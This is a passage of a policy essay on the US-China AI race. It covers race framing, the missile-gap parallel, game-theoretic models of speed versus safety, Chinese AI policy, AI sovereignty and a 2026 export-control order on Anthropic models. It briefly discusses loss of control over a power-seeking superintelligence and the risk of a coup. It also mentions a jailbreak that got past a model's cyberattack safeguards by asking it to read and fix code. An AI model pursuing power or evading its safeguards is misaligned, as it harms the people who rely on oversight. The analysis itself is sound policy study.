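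The two periods overlap more than this suggests. Palantir and Scale wanted Pentagon money before 2023, and companies were still citing China to fight regulation in 2025. More accurately, the companies added a new request to the old one.

AI Now also acknowledges that the framing has hurt some companies. Export controls closed off a huge market for American chip makers, which left Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle deeply unhappy. So the industry has no single interest in which policies the race is used to justify. Anthropic and Nvidia take opposite sides on selling chips to China, and both present their preference as the way for America to win. Transformer finds the same flexibility in government, where the Biden administration used the race to justify denying China technology and the Trump administration used it to justify spreading American technology as widely as possible. But this doesn't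 prove that the race is a pretext, because people can agree that a race is real and still disagree about how to win it.

By 2025, the race framing no longer depended on companies to spread it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he said America, not China, must lead the world in AI. It also quotes a Senate hearing that May, where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the hearing to ask for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

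### How a false belief can come true

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Critics of race framing fear that believing in an AI race could create one in much the same way.

Suppose that no Chinese leader plans to reach superintelligence first, but American officials believe that China's leaders do. The officials cut off China's supply of advanced chips, spend more on military AI and announce that they are seeking global dominance. Chinese leaders see a stronger country withholding an important technology and seeking to dominate, and some who had thought of AI mainly as a way to make factories more productive wonder whether they have underestimated it. They pay for domestic chips and larger models, share less research,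 and listen less to colleagues who favour restraint. American analysts notice the new effort and conclude that they were right all along. China's leaders now do have the intentions that the analysts attributed to them, but the analysts are unlikely to discover that American actions caused the change.

This differs from an ordinary security dilemma because it begins with a mistake, whereas a security dilemma can arise even when both sides have their facts right. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the two sides may not agree on what they are competing for. Some people want to be first to superintelligence, while others think that is a fantasy but still want their country ahead in a useful technology, and both groups will support some of the same policies. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what a nuclear weapon could do.

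Some evidence supports parts of this process. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the step where restraint loses its supporters. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks took it as proof that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. But a private company's release of a good model is weak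 evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

The process could also stall. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is not consistent behavior for a government in a race. Neither country yet shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. China may also need no American encouragement. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and they may have adopted that goal independently.

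### The missile gap

Americans have exaggerated a rival's lead before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By the following summer American intelligence officials thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years. That was far more than the United States planned to have, and people called the difference the missile gap.

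Some of those who warned about the missile gap had something to gain. The Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles, favoured high estimates of the Soviet force. Senator Stuart Symington, who pressed the issue hardest, got information from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice-president at Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in the 1960 presidential election.

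Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap did not exist. In September 1961 intelligence officials cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a fleet of submarines to carry others. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to make up for his weakness by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and within about a decade his successors had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. The Soviets might have built these even without the American buildup, particularly after backing down over Cuba. But by 1970 the two countries were certainly in the race that the Americans had largely imagined in 1960.

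The parallel supports the critics' view that interested parties can inflate a threat and that a country's response to the inflated threat can outlast the mistake. It does not support the idea that the rival is harmless. The Soviet Union was hostile and was building missiles, and Khrushchev did as much as anyone to spread the false figures.

The claim of a missile gap could be refuted because missiles could be photographed and counted. "Beating China" at AI has no agreed measure, which is why The Intercept (2019) asked, "Beat them at what, exactly?" If nobody has defined victory, a contractor or a lobbyist can keep saying that the country is behind without being proved wrong.

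### Motives and evidence

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to warn people about burglary, and burglary does happen. But the company's warning is weaker evidence than a neighbour's, and a sensible customer would also check the crime figures.

The critics' case is most persuasive where someone checked a claim about the race. According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI raised its billions from Microsoft and other investors instead. The official's conclusion is much better evidence than the general observation that AI companies want money, because it concerns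 a specific claim about China and comes from someone in a position to judge it.

Other evidence suggests that many people who describe AI as a race are sincere. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that, in every background conversation, senior Biden officials came back to keeping China from winning in AI. Anonymous officials have less reason to perform, though these officials knew they were talking to journalists. Whatever its other motives, Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's sincerity is harder to judge. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a reason to talk up the technology, but a sincere believer who could raise the money would also invest this way.

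Some companies also seem to hold incompatible beliefs. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts the story that AI is dangerous enough that its development should slow down with the story that America must speed up to beat China, and finds it weird that many of the biggest players want to believe both. Holding both beliefs is convenient for a company that wants lighter rules and a reputation for responsibility. It isn't necessarily dishonest, since Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both reconcile the two by arguing for building a lead and then using part of it for safety.

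The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses in its article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded two research centres, CSET and RAND, which the article says helped shape Biden's policy of containing China, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Since one funder has supported both the race story and its critics, funding is a poor guide to who is right. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. The conclusion that nobody is racing is clearly useful to people who want AI development to slow down. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced in *Best Paper Award* that the Partnership on AI, which includes the leading AI companies, sponsored the prize for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 paper. That paper warned against a race, so the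 prize hardly suggests that its sponsors wanted one.

A more serious weakness is that the critics depend on one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and Amadori and colleagues both rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for the claim that Americans constructed the story, and the Transformer article is by one of his co-authors. It is also not clear that only Americans tell the story. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named Edelman said that some people on both sides "absolutely see this as a race".

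But the Transformer article also quotes China specialists who had no part in the paper. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Graham Webster of Stanford finds little of Silicon Valley's "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in Chinese debate. Because they are describing China itself, their accounts bear directly on whether the story is true, regardless of what the Americans who tell it stand to gain.

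## The case that racing endangers every competitor

Some researchers doubt that winning a race to superintelligence would be good even for the winner. People who put staying ahead first assume it would be. The researchers' warning applies to any country that tries to win, whether or not the United States and China are already racing. If the researchers are right, putting global supremacy first defeats its own purpose, because a government that gave up everything else to win would endanger the country it wanted to protect.

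### Being overtaken, going to war, losing control

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung describe three risks in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A racing country may be overtaken, provoke a war, or finish first and lose control of the AI it has built.

The risk of being overtaken is the weakest reason not to race, since a country that stays out can be overtaken too. It is a reason not to race only if racing makes the rival try harder. Rendall and his co-authors think racing would do so, and they share the critics' fear that even talk of a race could push China into racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

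War could start in several ways. Armies that automate their weapons leave their leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. Governments could also misjudge their strength. Analysts cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win, and one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Finally, a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happens.

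Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last possibility. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 rather than let the balance of power shift. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could disarm a nuclear power in a single strike. Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that a leader might still strike first merely because they believe it could.

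The new danger is losing control of AI, which threatens everyone. Developers train a model by rewarding what it does, but they mostly can't see why it behaves that way, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might harm people without any hostility, just by using resources they need. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. A race leaves developers less time and money to work out how to control AI, and gives the least careful developer the most influence over the outcome.

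Aschenbrenner proposed that America build a lead and use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would not attack while America pulled ahead and that the American government would want to use its lead this way. They also say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. That is a bit harsh, since in September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. But the accord doesn't limit the speed of development, so it doesn't commit anyone to using a lead for safety.

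They also suggest that a country solve alignment problems and give the solutions away, which it can do without its rival's agreement. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, for a similar reason.

### Turning the premises against the race

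In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it self-defeating. They accept the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

On those assumptions, a rival has as much reason to stop the leader as the leader has to build. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

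- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the leader has no reason to race either.
- The leader hides its progress. This is unlikely to work, because other states can watch its data centres, energy use and supply chains.
- The rival thinks it will win. But then the race must be very close, which leaves no spare time for safety.

Good security can stop a rival's spies from stealing the research and eliminating the lead, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

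The same assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful. If AI improved gradually, other states would keep up or intervene before anyone had a decisive advantage, so an advantage that large probably requires a sudden jump in ability. A sudden jump would leave developers the least time to check that their control methods still work. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also do more harm than losing control of a weaker one.

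Even if a country gets past both dangers, whoever controls its superintelligence, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that races to save its democracy from China might lose it anyway. Racing also makes a coup harder for the public to prevent, because the project has to move fast and in secret.

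This argument works only against people who accept its first assumption. It is weak against David Sacks, who wants Americans to supply most of the world's AI and rejected talk of a rapid take-off. Katzke and Futerman concede this, and say that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Showing that a race is dangerous also doesn't prove that it is worse than letting a rival build superintelligence alone.

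They give an example in which racing is rational. In it, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if they don't. The leaders regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so they build. But their decision depends on what they expect China to do, and if they thought the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would hold back.

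That is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. They illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0, but their table swaps these two payoffs, which would make holding back always the better choice. With the corrected numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, though even that much trust is hard to establish.

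### What a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety, which later work builds on. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI succeeds equals the winning team's safety level. If it doesn't succeed, it causes a disaster.

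A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
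- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and can expect just under *s* − *d*.

The follower gains by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader's best safety level is therefore *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because the follower would overtake it at a higher level and a lower level would add risk with no benefit.

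Suppose the lead is 0.3. With enmity 1, the leader can keep its lead only if its safety is at most 0.3, so the risk of disaster is at least 70%. With enmity 0.5, it can raise safety to 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40%. With enmity 0.3, it can choose complete safety. A leader facing enmity 0.5 can't go above 0.6 because the follower would then do better by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.8, for example, the follower could expect 0.4 by waiting and almost 0.5 by overtaking.

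The risk of disaster for other leads follows from the same formula:

| Size of lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The risk falls as the lead grows, which supports Anthropic and Aschenbrenner, who want a large lead. It also falls as enmity falls, which supports the opposing camp, who want the United States and China to trust each other more. Because the risk depends only on the ratio of enmity to lead, a policy that increases both by half leaves the risk unchanged. If the policy widens the lead by half but doubles the enmity, the risk rises. Chip export controls can usefully be judged this way. Anthropic defends them because they protect the lead, while Jeffrey Ding criticises them because they discourage cooperation.

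Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams through shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims, writing that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also found that adding teams usually increases the danger, and that knowing teams' capabilities can increase it too. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners.

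The percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the race. One team is given the lead, so it doesn't have to do anything provocative to get it. Nobody attacks, steals an AI model or signs an agreement, and a team that loses stops building. Taking care always slows a team down, although in practice some precautions, such as guarding an AI model against theft, would protect the lead. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win, as people who said "better dead than red" during the Cold War claimed to feel.

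### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), working at the American research organisation RAND, model when restraint is possible. Two equal countries each choose to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace has a probability *x*, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates.

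The result depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), exceeds *c*. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first country and 20 to the second, and a careful country beats a hasty one a quarter of the time. The expected gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table shows a country's expected payoff for each combination of choices, first if the loss from the danger, *c*, is 10 and then if it is 30.

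| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It is careful alone | 30 | 10 |

When the danger is set at 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is set at 30, a country prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too, the situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on governments' estimates of the danger.

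In the RAND model, a country never gains by being the only careful one, because the model assumes that one hasty country is enough to expose both to the full danger. A country that holds back alone faces the same danger with a smaller chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's safety level matters, so in their model a competitor that is behind may hold back if the leader is far enough ahead. The RAND model also starts both countries level, so it can't test whether a lead improves safety. In both models, restraint becomes easier the less a country loses by coming second.

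Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to race, with some chance each time that AGI arrives. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. If careful development pays better in the meantime, and AGI seems far off, the countries can keep cooperating even when the final prize would tempt them to race. If AGI seems close, those ordinary returns hardly matter. Convincing a government that AGI is two years away may therefore make it less willing to hold back, unless it is also convinced that the danger is greater than the prize. In a follow-up, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation.

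### Would a leader slow down by itself?

One counterargument is that a country with a comfortable lead would slow down without any agreement, because it has the most to lose from an accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In its model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, and the harm from a catastrophe can far exceed the benefit of winning.

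For two evenly matched, bitter enemies who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas predict that both will race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

If one of them has a lead of 0.3, on the scale used in Armstrong's model, the leader pauses however little harm a catastrophe would do, because it still has an 82% chance of beating a racing rival. The laggard races unless a catastrophe is about four times as bad as winning is good, since racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%. Even when the laggard races, the overall risk of catastrophe is less than 3%, compared with 15% if both race.

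Armstrong and colleagues get a 70% risk for the same lead and the same hostility. The results differ mostly because of how much a reckless follower can gain. In their model, a follower that gives up all safety can make up a lead of almost 1, while a racing state in Roussel's model gains only 0.15. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has seven authors, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute. The institute has called for a ban on superintelligence, so those two may welcome a model in which states choose to pause, though anyone can check the formulas.

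*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that laggards take more risks, since players in the experiment developed less safely when they fell behind. But the game was short, and players put only themselves at risk. The researchers also found the effect while exploring their data, so it needs a test designed in advance.

A leader's restraint does less good if its rivals are close. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal laboratories going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule, and the rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory slows to the rule's pace, the others slow part of the way, and the industry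 gets part of the benefit.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that the laboratories would choose to race that fast. The results are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. They do give a reason why each laboratory goes faster than is good for all of them, because each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a share of the danger.

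### Kreps's case for going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the RAND collection that a faster race could make war less likely. She thinks states fight mostly because they misread each other. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's abilities and intentions, and they had crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects the most dangerous time to be the long period before AGI, when everyone knows that something powerful is coming but not how close the others are. Getting through that period quickly would leave less time for mistakes.

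Kreps also thinks AGI could help once it arrives. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. If several governments used compatible systems, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She accepts that leaders could trust such systems when they are wrong, and wants armed forces to start testing them early.

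In the next paper, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues the opposite, that speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. He says outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold one back for many months. He accepts that better testing procedures explain part of the change.

The two also disagree about timing. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, the period that worries Kreps will be short anyway, so hurrying through it would gain little.

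Kreps's argument also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can roughly judge their rivals' progress from published test results and the computing power those rivals use. But she admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own could end up at a disadvantage, and a race makes hiding more tempting.

Even if governments were open, their openness might reduce one danger and increase another. Seeing a rival's progress clearly could prevent an accidental war, as Kreps wants, but in Armstrong's model it also leads a team with a close rival to take less care. Gan finds that a more radical kind of openness would remove the reason to hurry. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of a common rule. But the discoveries would also reach foreign rivals,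 so a government that wanted to keep its lead would have to forbid publication.

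## How China and other governments see the contest

China's government describes several goals for AI in its own documents, whereas in models of the AI race every competitor usually pursues the same prize. It wants to lead in AI, to have the technology in factories, clinics and government offices within a few years, and to stop depending on foreign chips. It also wants developing countries to have a say in how the world governs AI.

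### Adoption and self-reliance

In its AI+ Initiative, China's State Council (2025) told ministries and provinces to use AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The council counts AI-equipped phones and internet-connected cars as smart devices, so China could make much of the progress toward these targets as people replace their old phones. A country can also meet them without having the world's best AI model.

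Transformer points out that the document never mentions AGI. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI". China's economic planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which still gives a country most of its benefit when adopted late.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030, is more competitive. China's legislature approved it on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The plan has one clause on AGI, about exploring paths towards it, and gives much more attention to chips. Chips come first on its list of technologies in which China must make breakthroughs, along with machine tools and basic software, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the planners' promise of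 "extraordinary measures".

DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades. It also notes that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The plan's passages on self-reliance express a wish that predates those restrictions, though the restrictions probably made it more urgent.

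China's fifteenth five-year plan aims to make the country first, or joint first, in more fields of technology. *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, by Liao, says the government also wants to "seize the commanding heights" of AI's use in industry, while another English translation has the milder "strategic advantages". Liao admires the plan and has no reason to make it sound aggressive, and the Chinese word does mean high ground that dominates a battlefield. But the phrase refers to using AI in industry, which is some way from building superintelligence first and ruling the world with it. The tone has also become more confident. Meicen Sun, one of the researchers MIT FutureTech quotes, says that five years ago Chinese science policymakers still mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

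### China's offer to other countries

China sounds most cooperative when it addresses other countries. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed exclusive blocs and technological monopolies. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan for global dominance, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The five-year plan lists among its aims this organisation and an AI platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. The State Council calls AI an "international public good", promises to help poorer countries build it, and wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it.

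These proposals also suit China. Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, and many developing countries are on good terms with Beijing. Dario Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, by contrast, would leave China out. China also has reason to object to technological monopolies because it cannot buy the best chips.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, goes further and writes that China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce America's lead. He offers no evidence, but the suspicion is reasonable because the side that is behind usually likes rules more than the side that is ahead. However, the five-year plan also promises stronger security assessments, registration of algorithms and action against deepfakes inside China. These rules bind Chinese companies, so their purpose is probably not to slow down American ones.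 China has also discussed AI directly with Washington, including in talks between Xi and President Trump.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour. "Informatisation" connected them with sensors and networks, so that a tank could receive its target's position. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI helps commanders to decide and unmanned weapons to act. For example, fifty drones might divide up targets among themselves.

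The People's Liberation Army is pursuing all three stages at once, but Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the new plan gives priority to the last. The government wants to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent forces and of ways to counter an enemy's. It also wants to make it easier for the army to adopt civilian technology, and it wants the military and civilian sectors to share standards. A company that builds better factory robots under the civilian AI+ Initiative may therefore later supply the army, which makes the initiative less reassuring to foreign militaries.

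The United States does much the same. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks (Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026).

In a 2021 position paper for UN weapons talks, China's diplomats urged countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China has also supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but it defined them very narrowly. A weapon counts only if it meets several conditions, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by banning it.

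The Fudan researchers in Shanghai are franker than the diplomats. They write that major states treat technological autonomy and rapid progress as core matters of national security, and that none is inclined to limit its own capabilities. They offer this as a description and don't exempt China. Official Chinese statements are cooperative about who should govern and benefit from AI, but competitive about chips, industry and weapons. China's actions are better evidence of whether it is racing than any of these texts.

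### AI nationalism and the layers of control

Other governments worry about both powers. The British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted this in his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He argued that as AI became more important to economies and armies, governments would try to build up their own AI industries, block foreign takeovers, restrict the movement of researchers and close their economies, and that an arms race would speed up. Hogarth asked whether Britain would have been better off if DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had stayed independent. He was forecasting more than recommending, and he hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good, a phrase Chinese officials now use.

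The more common term today is AI sovereignty, a state's ability to use and govern AI without depending on a foreign government or company. Few countries have it completely, because an AI service is built in layers and a country may control only some of them.

| Layer | A common form of dependence | If the foreign supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Imported gas or electricity | Power becomes dearer or scarce |
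| Chips | Nvidia designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Installed chips keep working, but expansion stops |
| Data centres | American cloud companies | Service can end at once |
| Models | American models reached over the internet | Service can end at once; a downloaded model keeps working |
| Data | Records held by a foreign company | The country may lose access to its own records |
| Law | Suppliers that answer first to another country's rules | National rules have little left to govern |

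A French hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' notes can run a French model in a data centre near Paris, on French electricity and under French law, and still need Nvidia chips. That dependence is real, but losing the supply would take years to stop the service because the chips the hospital already uses will keep working. If the hospital instead sends its notes to an American model over the internet, it could lose the service within hours.

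Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad, so a judge in Virginia may be able to obtain data that one of them keeps on a server in Frankfurt.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the United States showed how quickly access to AI models could be lost. Anthropic received an export control order that day covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

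In its letter, the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. According to the company, the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

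On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce. Anthropic had by then added safeguards against the jailbreak, so either there was a flaw to fix or the safeguards were a condition of resuming business.

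The order is hard to explain as simply an attempt to stay ahead of China. It shut down America's best public model for American users, and it treated a British nurse the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to stop Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, likewise argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. That is probably right about the motive, but governments that depend on American models have to plan for what Washington can do, and since 12 June they have known that it can cut off access.

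Foreign politicians mostly drew that conclusion. Four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the state would adopt AI based on technology from Mistral, a French company, and that France's domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, also reports that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, took the order as proof that relying too heavily on particular models makes a country vulnerable. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, though the hospitals were unlikely to have come to depend on it in three days.

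France still wanted access to American models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron used that week's G7 summit in Evian to seek it through "trusted partners", and met Amodei and Sam Altman there.

The immediate harm was small. AI Frontiers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable and still on sale, that open models were only months behind, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. It also correctly predicted that access would return, which happened within two weeks. Cybersecurity was the exception, and a longer order would have done the most damage there, because a company needs a strong model to find the holes in its software before an attacker with a similar model does. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, still thought Europe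 was better off without such risky models.

### What independence costs

The European Union was already worried about its dependence on foreign technology. It gets more than 80% of its technology from outside the bloc, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package meant to attract €422 billion over ten years for chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. It wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

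The Commission has not settled who will pay, and only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Full funding would provide about $49 billion a year for everything from chip factories to software. According to AI Frontiers, Meta alone will invest $125 billion in 2026, and its models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

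Other countries are trying to control fewer layers:

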